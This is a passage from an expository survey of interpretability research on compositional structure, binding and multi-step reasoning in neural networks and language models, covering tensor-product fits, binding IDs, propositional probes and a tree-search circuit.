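In 2023, Lake and Baroni showed that a network could acquire the assumption from training. They gave a standard transformer many small problems, each with a few example commands and a new combination to work out. This is called meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn from the examples in its input. After training, they froze the weights and gave it new problems, and it solved nearly all of them. The combinations in these problems were unfamiliar, but the network had trained on many problems of the same kind, and it did not extend the skill to entirely different kinds. Russin and colleagues suggest that people may have a similar limitation, set by evolution and experience.

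Training on large amounts of text may have a similar effect, because many passages introduce something new and then use it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored 16.7 percent on a SCAN test of new combinations with an ordinary prompt, and up to 99.7 percent with prompts that encouraged it to work in steps or ordered the examples from easy to hard. The weights were the same in both cases, so the low score does not show that the model was unable to combine the parts, though some researchers take such sensitivity to the prompt as a sign that the ability is fragile.

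In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues conclude that compositional behaviour is no longer good evidence that human minds use symbols in a way that networks do not. They cite language models that can write a proof, in the style of Shakespeare, that there are infinitely many primes, and a finding that about 67 percent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. They acknowledge some failures, such as models responding differently to a dangerous request when its capitalisation or spelling changes. But people are not perfectly systematic either. For example, knowledge about the world interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is valid.

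Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbols may still be the right way to describe the problem that a network has learned to solve, because these networks learn from language and computer code, which symbolic systems generated. They recommend studying the network's internal mechanisms to find out whether symbols also describe how it solves the problem.

A system can pass a behavioural test of compositionality without having compositional representations, and can fail one despite having them. In Evans's toy language, a speaker who has memorised every sentence can match one who uses rules until someone introduces a new word, and it is hard to be sure what is new to a model trained on much of the internet. To see how a compositional system can fail, suppose it represents colour and shape separately, but its prior odds that a circle is red rather than blue are 99 to 1. If a picture favours blue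 by 20 to 1, the combined odds still favour red by 99 to 20, so the prior odds lead the system to label a blue circle red.

### Searching for subroutines

That last example is based on one from *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023), which looked for compositional structure inside networks. In one of its tasks, a network sees four pictures, each showing two shapes, and has to pick the odd one out. In three, one shape is inside the other and touches it, while the fourth breaks this rule. A network could solve the task by detecting "inside" and "touching" separately and combining the results, or by learning a single template for both.

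The researchers trained networks until they solved the task almost perfectly, then froze the weights. They searched for a subnetwork, a small set of weights that could detect "inside" with all the other weights switched off. If the network has a separate detector for "inside", this subnetwork should do better on puzzles where the odd picture violates only the "inside" condition than on puzzles where it violates only the "touching" condition. Removing the subnetwork from the full network should then impair performance on the "inside" puzzles more than on the "touching" puzzles. If the network relies on one template, neither test should show a difference.

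The results were mostly consistent with separate detectors, both in image networks and in BERT-Small, a language model tested on grammatical agreement. But when the rule combined touching with the number of shapes, one type of image network had a compact subnetwork for touching, while its detection of number seemed to be spread over many weights. Lepori and colleagues also ran their search on networks with random weights, and three of the patterns they had found, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from the random ones. Training BERT-Small on ordinary text beforehand made its subnetworks more reliably separate, but similar prior training did not help the image networks.

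This is evidence that a network can learn to divide a task into parts without anyone designing the division. But the researchers had to name the parts in advance, and the parts are steps of a computation, so they need not correspond to parts of a representation. The task also doesn't require binding. "Inside and touching" is the same condition as "touching and inside", so a network can apply it without assigning anything to a role.

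### Replacing activations with an equation

McCoy and colleagues test for binding more directly with a method called DISCOVER. They replace a network's activations with the output of a tensor product equation and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

Their simplest example is a network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder compresses the list into one vector, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector alone, so the vector must contain both the letters and their order. The researchers choose a set of fillers and roles, here the letters and their positions, and train the equation to produce vectors as close as possible to the encoder's. Training adjusts the filler and role vectors and the final transformation, but not the network. The researchers then feed the equation's vectors to the original decoder and count how often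 it gets the whole list right.

The choice of roles matters. McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes, which can be illustrated with the letter M in the list Q M Z C:

| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | Third from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | Second from the left and third from the right | 21 |
| Wickelroles | Between Q and Z | 729 |
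| Bag-of-words | Present | 1 |

Each scheme makes different predictions about the activations. With left-to-right roles, the vectors must satisfy

$$\text{QMZ} - \text{QS} + \text{VS} = \text{VMZ}$$

because the first-place Q cancels, the second-place S cancels, and V takes first place. With right-to-left roles, Q is third from last in QMZ but second from last in QS, so it does not cancel and the equation fails. A network could violate the predictions of every scheme, so success is not guaranteed.

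In ten copies of the reversing network, bidirectional roles let the decoder reproduce at least 99.98 percent of the lists. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did badly. Bag-of-words roles, which discard order, failed as expected.

McCoy and colleagues then tried four network designs on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. Bidirectional roles worked well for all 12 combinations of design and task. The lowest mean accuracy was 0.973, for a transformer that had to compress the whole list into one vector before reversing it, and the other 11 were above 0.99. Wickelroles always did worse, even though there are far more of them, which gave the equation more numbers to adjust. The researchers also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. Bag-of-words roles now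 worked reasonably well, so the method does not find order regardless of whether the task requires it.

### Sentences in a full stop

Language models produce a separate activation for every word, so it is less obvious where to look for the representation of a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the full stop because the models they studied process text from left to right, which makes it the first place where information about the complete sentence is available. They recorded the full stop's activation in seven openly available models, after lists of words, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and sentences with more varied grammar.

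To check that these activations contained the sentences, they trained decoders to write out the text before each full stop. An answer counted as correct only if every word was right. The decoders recovered every simple sentence, and usually more than 85 percent of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences. They then gave the same decoders vectors from the tensor product equation. With subject, verb and object as roles, accuracy on simple sentences was again perfect. Bidirectional roles worked well for the lists and the complex sentences.

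For complex sentences, roles based on grammar did substantially worse than bidirectional roles. This was unexpected, because earlier probing studies had found a lot of grammatical information in language models. The decoders might have favoured information about order because they had learned to write words in order, so the researchers trained new decoders to produce parse trees instead. Bidirectional roles still did better. So the activation at the full stop seems to resemble a numbered list of words more than a parsed sentence. A numbered list still binds words to roles, but it doesn't record which noun a clause describes, so something else would have to determine that.

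These results also leave open whether the language models use the structure, because the researchers trained the decoders themselves.

### Six tasks in one language model

McCoy and colleagues addressed this by studying the language model GPT-OSS on six tasks: doing short sums, drawing conclusions from syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced its activations for every word of the problem at all 25 layers, left those for the fixed instructions and the answer unchanged, and let the model continue from there.

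Under the most successful scheme, each word's activation contains that word and all earlier ones, with roles designed for the task. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the activation for "helped" would contain "spy" as the subject noun. The role also depends on which word's activation it is in, so "spy" has a different role in the activation for "helped" than in the one for "poet". With these roles, average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on every task, with the largest drop in arithmetic. Schemes in which each activation encoded only its own word did worse, which suggests that the model combines information from several words in each activation.

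GPT-OSS can therefore do these tasks with activations built entirely from fillers and roles. The model still has to carry out the tasks. In a sum, for example, the equation supplies the numbers, the signs and their positions, and the model calculates the answer. McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that they study the structure of representations and leave open how the network builds them and how later steps use them.

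### Moving an adjective

If the equation describes the activations correctly, adding and subtracting its terms should change which problem the model solves. To turn $-2 + 3 \times -4$ into $-2 + 8 \times -4$, the researchers subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role. The answer should change from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind succeeded 97.8 percent of the time.

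They could also keep a word but change its role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then answered as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". On the task of putting a sentence into the present tense, moving an adjective succeeded 98 percent of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase, which requires many more edits, succeeded 89.2 percent. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edits on the six tasks was 90.3 percent.

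These edits are strong evidence for binding, because they work only if the model uses both the word and its role. They also bear on structure-sensitive processing, since the output changes as the new arrangement requires. Editing a word's own activation was usually enough to change the word, but changing a role generally required editing the activations of later words too. The model therefore seems to store a word's identity locally and spread information about structure over the sentence.

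A sceptic could still say that the edits merely change a word's place in a numbered list. McCoy and colleagues tested this by making two changes that are identical in terms of word order but different in grammar:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

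In both pairs, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth. In the first pair, it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object. In the second, it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. If the edits affected only word order, the vectors for one change should work equally well for the other. The researchers tested eight pairs of changes like these, and edits succeeded 94 to 100 percent of the time on the sentences they were meant for. When the researchers swapped the edits, 12 of the 16 combinations succeeded no more than 7 percent of the time. The other four, all involving relative clauses, succeeded 38 to 61 percent of the time.

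So GPT-OSS is sensitive to grammatical roles in these tasks, although its handling of relative clauses may partly depend on word order. This doesn't conflict with the results for full stops, because the edits changed the activations of many words throughout the sentence. A model could keep grammatical information with the words and still store something closer to a numbered list at the full stop.

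### Ruling out one code per pair

The successful substitutions do not by themselves show that the network reuses parts. The equation could still fit perfectly if the network had an unrelated vector for every combination, such as one for C in third place and another for C in fourth. The factored Othello probe had the same weakness, because it also worked on an artificial code without shared parts.

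Suppose there are two letters, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two positions with the same two vectors. Multiplying a letter vector by a position vector then gives a grid with a single 1, in a different cell for each of the four pairs. The final transformation can assign any vector to each cell, so the equation works as a lookup table even though it still has the form of a tensor product.

McCoy and colleagues therefore left out some letter-position pairs when they trained the equation. The training data might include C in other positions and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. The equation can predict the vector for the missing pair if the network builds it from shared parts, but has no basis for a prediction if the network has an unrelated vector for every pair.

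The researchers compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose a list of six letters contains three unseen pairs. The decoder can place the other three letters correctly and then guess the order of the three left over. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so it will be right one time in six. With $n$ unseen pairs, the baseline is $1/n!$. With one unseen pair, the baseline is 100 percent because only one place is left, so a single pair cannot serve as a test. With four pairs, it is about 4 percent.

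With larger numbers of unseen pairs, average accuracy was well above the baseline for 11 of the 12 combinations of network design and letter task, though some of these results varied a lot between runs. The exception was the standard transformer on the interleaving task. The equation also predicted unseen pairs at full stops in all seven language models, except in the first layer of some of them. In GPT-OSS, it succeeded on every task except arithmetic. On the arithmetic problems the researchers used to choose their settings, accuracy with two unseen pairs was 43 percent, below the baseline of 50 percent.

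Arithmetic was also the task in which replacing the activations reduced accuracy the most. GPT-OSS may represent numbers in a way that a set of separate fillers captures poorly. The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters in a line would be one such representation, because neighbouring numbers on a curve are not independent parts.

The test also depends on a penalty that McCoy and colleagues added to encourage the equation to use few dimensions, which makes the lookup-table solution harder to reach. In a comparison on three language models, the equation got none of the examples with five unseen pairs right without the penalty, and between 86 and 90 percent with it. The penalty seems to help the equation find shared structure that is already there, since it contains no information about which vector a network uses for an unseen pair. The researchers also built one network with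 tensor products and another with an unrelated random vector for every pair. The equation matched both networks when it was fitted to all the pairs, but it predicted unseen pairs only in the network with tensor products.

### How much the fit establishes

Although the researchers supplied the fillers and roles, they mostly did not put the structure into the model. If GPT-OSS had the same activations whether "spy" was the subject or the object, training would give those two roles the same effect, and the equation could not add the distinction to the model. McCoy and colleagues say they chose tasks where the relevant roles are easy to guess so that they could concentrate on how a network encodes them. An earlier version of the method learned its own roles, but it has not replaced their hand-designed schemes in these experiments.

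A successful scheme may, however, contain more information than the network does. Bidirectional roles include all the information in left-to-right roles, so they can also fit a network that encodes only positions counted from the left. To find out which roles a network uses, researchers would have to simplify the scheme until removing anything else damaged the fit. McCoy and colleagues did not do this, because they wanted to know whether any tensor product would fit. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that these networks bind parts to roles than that they use any particular list of roles.

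Larger schemes also have more numbers to adjust. In five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the winning scheme had more roles than the bidirectional scheme it beat. The researchers reply that the winning scheme also won on syllogisms, where it had fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956). In the code task, a simpler scheme with 99 roles slightly outperformed a bidirectional one with 1,329. These results and the failure of Wickelroles make it unlikely that size explains the overall pattern, although it might explain some of the smaller differences.

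The choice of tasks limits the conclusion more seriously. A short computer program could solve all six tasks perfectly, and the sentences came from templates with a limited vocabulary. A network that represents "The spy helped the poet" with fillers and roles might treat sarcasm, metaphor or an unfinished sentence differently. McCoy and colleagues accept that their tasks are fully systematic and that most natural language is not. Their filler vectors also stay the same across the positions and sentences tested, but this is limited evidence for stable content because words like "spy" and "poet" never appeared in contexts that might change their meaning.

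They also did not test whether roles can contain further structures. Their equations use a fixed list of roles, even for sentences with relative clauses, although tensor products can in principle have parts within parts. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a network could represent sentences of any length, which the argument from productivity requires. They do support reuse and binding in a restricted domain, and they show that some later processing depends on the arrangement. This is a substantial part of what the language of thought hypothesis claims, but whether it amounts to a language of thought depends on the older dispute over whether parts must be literally present or need only be recoverable.

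### When the equation beats the activation

The decoders for complex sentences were trained on real full-stop activations. In one comparison, at the middle layer of GPT-OSS, they nevertheless reconstructed more sentences from the equation's approximations of those activations (96 percent) than from the activations themselves (71 percent).

McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence for limitivism, the view that real networks only approximate symbol systems. They argue that the full stop contains an imperfect tensor product. The decoder learns to rely on that structure, but the imperfections sometimes cause errors. The equation provides the same structure without the imperfections, so the decoder makes fewer errors.

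This explains why the decoder improves, but the equation's inputs probably contribute too. The equation receives every word of the sentence and its position, whereas the language model has to carry that information forward to the full stop and may lose some of it. Suppose the model usually keeps a record of the ninth word, but the record is sometimes too faint for the decoder to read. Training on many sentences gives the equation a typical vector for a word in ninth place, which it then adds every time. This makes the equation's output easier to decode than the model's own activations, but it doesn't tell us whether the differences between them are accidental.

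The result therefore doesn't settle whether the part of the activation that the equation misses is noise or does something useful. In related experiments, Zhang and McCoy found that the equation accounted for about 94 percent of the variation in the activations of small networks that copied and reversed sequences. The remaining 6 percent hardly mattered for the task, since the decoder was right 99.97 percent of the time when it used the equation's vectors. In three language models, they found that the equation accounted for a smaller share of the variation at full stops, though still more than 60 percent.

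The GPT-OSS results look similar, since the model lost little accuracy without the remainder, the part of its activations that the equation left out. This slightly favours the idea that the remainder is noise, at least for these tasks. But the remainder might matter for statistical guesswork, which these tasks need little of. A better test would check whether a model's answers get worse when its activations are replaced in the same way while it interprets ambiguous or idiomatic sentences.

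### Compositional representations without generalisation

If networks encode sentences using reusable representations of words and roles, their failures on SCAN and COGS are puzzling. A network with a vector for "hedgehog" and a vector for the object role seems to have everything it needs to represent "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence.

However, the tests measure different things. In COGS, the network's training data never included "hedgehog" as an object. In the DISCOVER experiments, the researchers left pairs out only when they trained the equation, and the network had already learned from a full range of combinations. Predicting a left-out pair therefore shows that the network's existing vectors follow a pattern, but not that the network would have produced the right vector for a combination it had never encountered.

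McCoy and colleagues illustrate the difference with word2vec, an early system that learned one vector for each word. Its vectors were known for relations such as

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}$$

which look compositional (later researchers have questioned how well they hold). But word2vec is only a lookup table. If "queen" had never occurred in its training text, training would have had no opportunity to move its vector to the right place, and the equation would have failed for that word. The regularity came from the data each word appeared in, and nothing in the system required new words to follow it.

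A larger network could similarly learn compositional representations only for combinations it has encountered. McCoy and colleagues suggest this possibility but have not shown that it explains the failures on COGS. If they are right, a trained network could have reusable parts and roles in its activations without a general procedure for combining them, and Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that nothing about networks makes systematicity necessary would still partly hold.

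Researchers could test this by training a network on sentences in which "hedgehog" is never an object, fitting the equation to those sentences, and then giving the network a sentence in which "hedgehog" is an object. If the new activation differs from the one the equation predicts, and replacing it with the prediction corrects the answer, the network goes wrong in building the representation. If the activation matches the prediction but the answer is wrong, the network goes wrong in later processing.

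## Circuit studies of bound facts and proof-like reasoning

McCoy and colleagues' equations describe how a network encodes words and their roles, but not how later steps retrieve the right word to answer a question. Circuit studies try to trace those steps. Much of the work on bound facts uses short texts about a few people and their attributes, because a model can answer questions about these texts only if it tracks which attribute belongs to whom.

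### Tags for people and countries

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A language model that answers "Bangkok" to a question about Bob can't have learned the pairing in training, because only this text contains it, so its activations must record who goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, called a binding ID. In their account, the activations for "Alice" and "France" both carry tag 1, and those for "Bob" and "Thailand" carry tag 2. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

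If this is right, the activation for "France" contains a country and a tag, and nothing else that affects the answer, so replacing it should change exactly one fact. Feng and Steinhardt call this factorizability. To test it, they ran the language model LLaMA-30B on a second text, in which the first country might be Peru. They then copied the activation for Peru over the one for France and left the rest unchanged. When they asked about Alice, the model gave a high probability to the answer for Peru, and its answer about Bob did not change. When they also replaced the activation for Alice with the one for the first person in the second text, the model paired the new person with the new country. When asked about Alice, it then gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities.

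Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the model was instead looking up whichever country stood in the right place in the text. They altered the information about word positions that the model uses, so that the two people, or the two countries, appeared to have swapped places. The answers hardly changed.

They also found that the tags combine with words by simple addition:

$$h_{\text{Alice}} = f_{\text{Alice}} + p_1, \qquad h_{\text{France}} = f_{\text{France}} + c_1$$

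Here each $f$ is the vector for a word, and $p_1$ and $c_1$ are the person's half and the country's half of tag 1. Averaging over 500 examples cancels the particular names and leaves the difference between two tags, such as $p_2 - p_1$. Adding this difference to Alice's activation and subtracting it from Bob's should swap their tags. After this change, no more than 3 percent of the model's answers matched the original text, compared with at least 99 percent before. Swapping the countries' tags as well brought the figure back to at least 97 percent, as expected, because each person's tag again matched the tag of the original country. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

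This is good evidence for both binding and reuse. The same difference vector works for any of the names, so the model doesn't need one atom for Alice in the first pair and an unrelated atom for Alice in the second. The tags also transfer between tasks. With three people and three countries, guessing gives 33 percent accuracy. Tags estimated from the same task gave 88 percent, tags from a task about fruit gave 80 percent, and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent. Tags from short biographies gave only 47 percent, and in one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

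Adding tags can bind words here only because each word has its own activation. If the model summed the four activations, the total would be the same whether Alice shared a tag with France or with Thailand. Tensor products solve this problem by multiplying. A tag also differs from a role such as subject or object, because it groups two items without specifying how they are related.

### What a propositional probe takes from the network

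In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used these tags to build a probe whose outputs look like logical formulas, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). Each of their texts describes two people and gives a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each, so a complete answer has six formulas.

The probe works in two stages. In the first, linear probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods in the text, word by word. Each probe has one direction for every value on a fixed list, and gives no output if no value scores above a threshold. The second stage attaches each detected country, occupation or food to the name whose tag is most similar to its own.

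To compare tags, the researchers needed to know which part of an activation contains them. They moved the tags of both pairs to the midpoint between them, so that the model could only guess, and then looked for changes to the activations that restored correct answers. In the language model Tulu-2-13B, changing 50 of the 5,120 dimensions was enough. When the probe used 50 random dimensions instead, the share of texts for which it produced a fully correct list fell from 97 percent to zero, so the probe depends on something specific in the network.

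Feng and colleagues trained the probe on simple template sentences and also tested it on short stories and on Spanish translations of them. It got all six formulas right for 97 percent of the template texts, 55 percent of the stories and 26 percent of the translations. Asking the model directly gave 100, 93 and 40 percent. But the probe's errors were often small. Its formulas for the stories had an average overlap of 90 percent with the correct ones, measured as the number of formulas in both lists divided by the number in either.

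The formulas suggest that the network contains small sentences, but much of their structure comes from the researchers:

| Part of LivesIn(Alice, Laos) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "Alice" and "Laos" | Activations, matched against the researchers' lists |
| The pairing of Alice with Laos | Similarity between tags in the activations |
| "LivesIn" | The researchers' rule that a country is where someone lives |
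| The order inside the brackets | The researchers' notation |

The probe never decodes the relation. Feng and colleagues say that they infer it from the type of attribute, which works because their texts mention countries only as places where people live. If a text said that Alice was born in Laos, or had never lived there, the same procedure would presumably still produce LivesIn(Alice, Laos), because it cannot output another relation or a negation. It also could not express that Alice admires Bob, since every formula pairs a name with an attribute. The probe therefore tests separability and one kind of binding, but not whether the network represents the predicate as a separate component.

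An earlier probe relied even more on the researchers for structure. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), the researchers wrote each candidate proposition in English, such as that a particular beaker holds some amount of a coloured liquid, and encoded it with a language model. They also chose which words' activations to compare the encoding with. Such a probe can show that the activations contain information about the beaker, but the researchers supply the whole proposition being tested.

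The network also may not keep all the facts together in the way a list of six formulas suggests, at least when the facts change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects are in several boxes and later sentences change what the boxes contain. Probes on the final word's activation in Llama-3.1-70B did not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes. The model may store pieces of information with the words they concern and combine them only when it has to answer.

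The formulas can nevertheless be more accurate than the model's own answers. When Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the template texts, the model's answers gave a fully correct list for only 7 percent of the texts, while the probe gave one for 98 percent. The texts still stated the original facts, so this result doesn't show that the model represented those facts as true.

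### Order, names and pointers

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that the tags are less abstract than they first seemed. The paper's texts list items in boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one direction in activation space tracks the order in which the boxes appear. Moving the activation for "Z" one step along this direction made the model answer that Box Z contains the stone, and moving it two steps made it answer that the box contains the map.

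This is consistent with the finding that changing word positions has little effect, because a box's place in the list is different from its word position in the text. Dai and colleagues separated the two by adding filler words, which change word positions but not the order of the boxes. A model could record that order as it processes the text, then use the record without going back to the word positions.

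The order is also encoded continuously. Each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size sometimes left the answer unchanged or skipped an item. A pairing that looks all-or-nothing in the output can therefore depend on a quantity that varies by degrees.

Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments used only two pairs, so every pair was either the first or the last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that order alone no longer explains the answers. They illustrate this with two short texts. In one, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last word of the second text into the first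 text, at a layer where the model had worked out what to look for but had not yet retrieved it. The new answer depends on what this activation contains:

| What the copied activation contains | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The place in the list (second) | Jam |
| The person in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the first three possibilities the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. They found that models use all three. In a list of 20 items, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers, and many of the other answers were items near the right place.

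These models need the pointer for some questions because information can only flow from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activation for "Tim" can't contain "tea", which the model has not read yet, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name stored together with "tea". To confirm that the copied activation contained a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers used a second text whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the first. Copying the activation no longer made the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later, after retrieval, did.

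They then described the three mechanisms in one equation. The score of item $i$ in the list is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,N(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items that place, person and pointer select. The brackets equal 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise, so person and pointer each favour a single item. Place favours a whole neighbourhood, described by a bell curve $N$ that is wider in the middle of the list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the equation's predictions for a small Gemma model had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities. Using only an exact place in the list gave 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely. The researchers found the same mixture in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters.

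These revisions count against the idea that the models bind facts with a single discrete tag, but not against binding itself, since the models do pair people with attributes and use the pairings. The models combine several imperfect clues and tend to confuse neighbouring entries, whereas a classical machine would follow a symbol to the right entry however long the list was.

### Reasoning trees in attention

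Retrieving a bound fact takes one step, but a proof takes several. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for these steps using attention weights, which measure how much a model draws on each earlier word when it computes the activation for the current one. They assumed that solving a problem correctly corresponds to a tree, with the given statements at the bottom and the conclusions drawn from them above. They used a probe to try to recover this tree from the attention weights, first classifying which statements are useful and then how high in the tree each one belongs.

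They compared the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a network with random weights. If the probe scores $F$ on the trained network and $F_{\text{rand}}$ on the random one, the reported score is

$$S = \frac{F - F_{\text{rand}}}{1 - F_{\text{rand}}}$$

so 0 means no better than on the random network, and 1 means perfect.

In one task, GPT-2 had to find the $k$-th smallest of 16 numbers. The tree has the $k$ smallest numbers at the bottom and the answer at the top. After training on the task with $k = 4$, GPT-2 was right 95 percent of the time, and the probe scored 0.88 for picking out the relevant numbers and 0.93 for identifying their heights in the tree. Before training, GPT-2 failed and the probe scored 0.21 and 0.08. Lower layers attended to all the relevant numbers and upper layers to the answer. Removing the 10 percent of attention heads that were most selective for the size of numbers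 greatly reduced accuracy, but removing 40 percent of the heads selective for position made little difference.

They also tested LLaMA-7B on ProofWriter, a set of small logic problems stated in English. With 24 statements to choose from and four worked examples in the prompt, the model was right 86 percent of the time. The probe scored only 0.09 for identifying the useful statements, but 0.80 for arranging them when given the useful ones. This second score correlated fairly strongly with the model's accuracy (0.71).

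Hou and colleagues conclude that language models often go through a process of multi-step reasoning. The evidence from ProofWriter is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they kept only problems with trees of at most one step and removed heads only in the number task. Attention weights also show where the model gets information, but not what it does with that information. A model that attends to "Anne is kind" and then to "kind people are happy" might apply the second statement as a rule, or might just associate Anne with happiness. The probe would find the same tree in both cases. On school science questions, the probe identified the useful statements almost perfectly (0.97), but the model answered only 56 percent of the one-step questions correctly.

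### A circuit that climbs a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, give a much more detailed account of a much simpler network. They trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees of 16 numbered nodes. The input lists the tree's edges in random order, then the goal and the root, and the network must output the path from the root to the goal. They trained it on 150,000 trees, and it found the complete path in 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones.

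If we read an edge from 7 to 3 as "if 7 then 3", finding a path is like building a chain of conditionals, and the network builds it backward from the conclusion. Suppose the edges include 7→3, 3→9 and 9→4, the goal is 4, and the path so far has reached 7. The first layer attaches the start of every edge to its end, so that the activation for the 4 in 9→4 also contains 9. It also copies the goal to the current position. The second layer finds the edge that ends in 4 and copies its start, 9. The third and fourth layers repeat this step, copying 3 and then 7. The network has now linked 7 to the goal, so it can output 3 as the next node.

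The researchers tested this account by swapping activations between trees. If the head in the third layer only writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. They made such swaps for every layer, and the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

The limit of five comes from the architecture. Each layer after the first can climb one edge, so a network with $L$ layers can climb at most $L - 1$. For longer paths, the network also starts climbing from other nodes. It stores these partial paths at positions in the input that it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them to the main path later. A linear probe decoded the partial paths with an F1 score of 0.93. Replacing them with partial paths from another tree barely changed the predictions for paths of up to five edges but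 clearly changed the predictions for longer ones. When this isn't enough, the network uses a heuristic that favours nodes with further branches below them.

The five layers that climb the tree have separate weights, so the network had to learn the same operation several times. By contrast, Fodor and Pylyshyn's imaginary tape machine could apply one rule as often as a problem required. A deeper network could handle longer chains, but there would still be a limit to the length it could handle in a single pass. A model that writes out its intermediate conclusions can spread the work over many passes. This network also writes out its path, but it has to choose the correct branch at the first node, before it can write anything that would help.

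### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

In a 1970 essay on grammar, the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that is guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly, as the law of gravity describes a falling stone. For guidance, Quine also required that the person know the rule and be able to state it. Two grammars may allow the same sentences, so that speakers' behaviour fits both, and we then need further evidence to say that one of them guides the speakers.

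A dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 shows that Quine's condition for guidance can't hold for every rule of inference. In a simplified version, a tortoise accepts "P" and "if P then Q" but refuses to conclude "Q". Achilles asks him to also accept that if "P" and "if P then Q" are both true, then "Q" is true. The tortoise accepts this and still refuses to conclude "Q", so Achilles needs another statement to connect all of these with "Q", and so on without end. To reach "Q", a thinker must at some point draw the conclusion rather than accept another statement.

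Dennett made a similar point about chess rules, but Carroll's dialogue applies it to logic itself. Failing to find a stored statement of "from P and if P then Q, infer Q" in a network is therefore no evidence against structure-sensitive processing. Brinkmann and colleagues' network, for example, has the edges in its activations and the rule for climbing them in its weights.

Guidance, in a sense that suits networks, would then require a mechanism that produces the right conclusion because of the form of the premises. Three findings bear on whether networks have such a mechanism, some much more than others.

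The weakest claim is that the model's output conforms to a rule. After further training, LLaMA correctly answered every one-step ProofWriter problem in Hou and colleagues' test. Those answers fit the rules of the problems, but a learned shortcut that works on this dataset would produce the same answers.

Researchers may also be able to decode an intermediate conclusion, such as a partial path. This makes some shortcuts less likely, but as with any decoded information, researchers need an intervention to show that the answer depends on it. Even if it does, the network may have reached the intermediate conclusion by association. Someone who has often seen rain and wet streets together can get from "it is raining" to "the street is wet" and then to "the street is slippery" without applying any general rule about conditionals.

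Only the finding that one mechanism applies the same operation to varying contents directly supports structure-sensitive processing. The swaps between trees come closest to showing this, because each head responded to the relevant node regardless of the rest of the tree. But the contents varied only within a set of 16 labels. The input also used different symbols for a node at the start of an edge and at its end, so the network had to learn separately for each label that the two symbols stand for the same node. We can think of the mechanism as a general operation that relies on a small table of these symbol pairs. Researchers could adapt Evans's test for speakers of a toy language by training the network on trees in which one label appears only at the end of a branch, and then putting that label in the middle of a path.

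This network only partly fits the stricter definition of inference, on which only the structure of the thoughts may cause the step. On short paths, climbing the tree explains the network's prediction almost entirely. On long paths, its preference for nodes with further branches also influences the prediction, although that preference is unrelated to whether a node leads to the goal.

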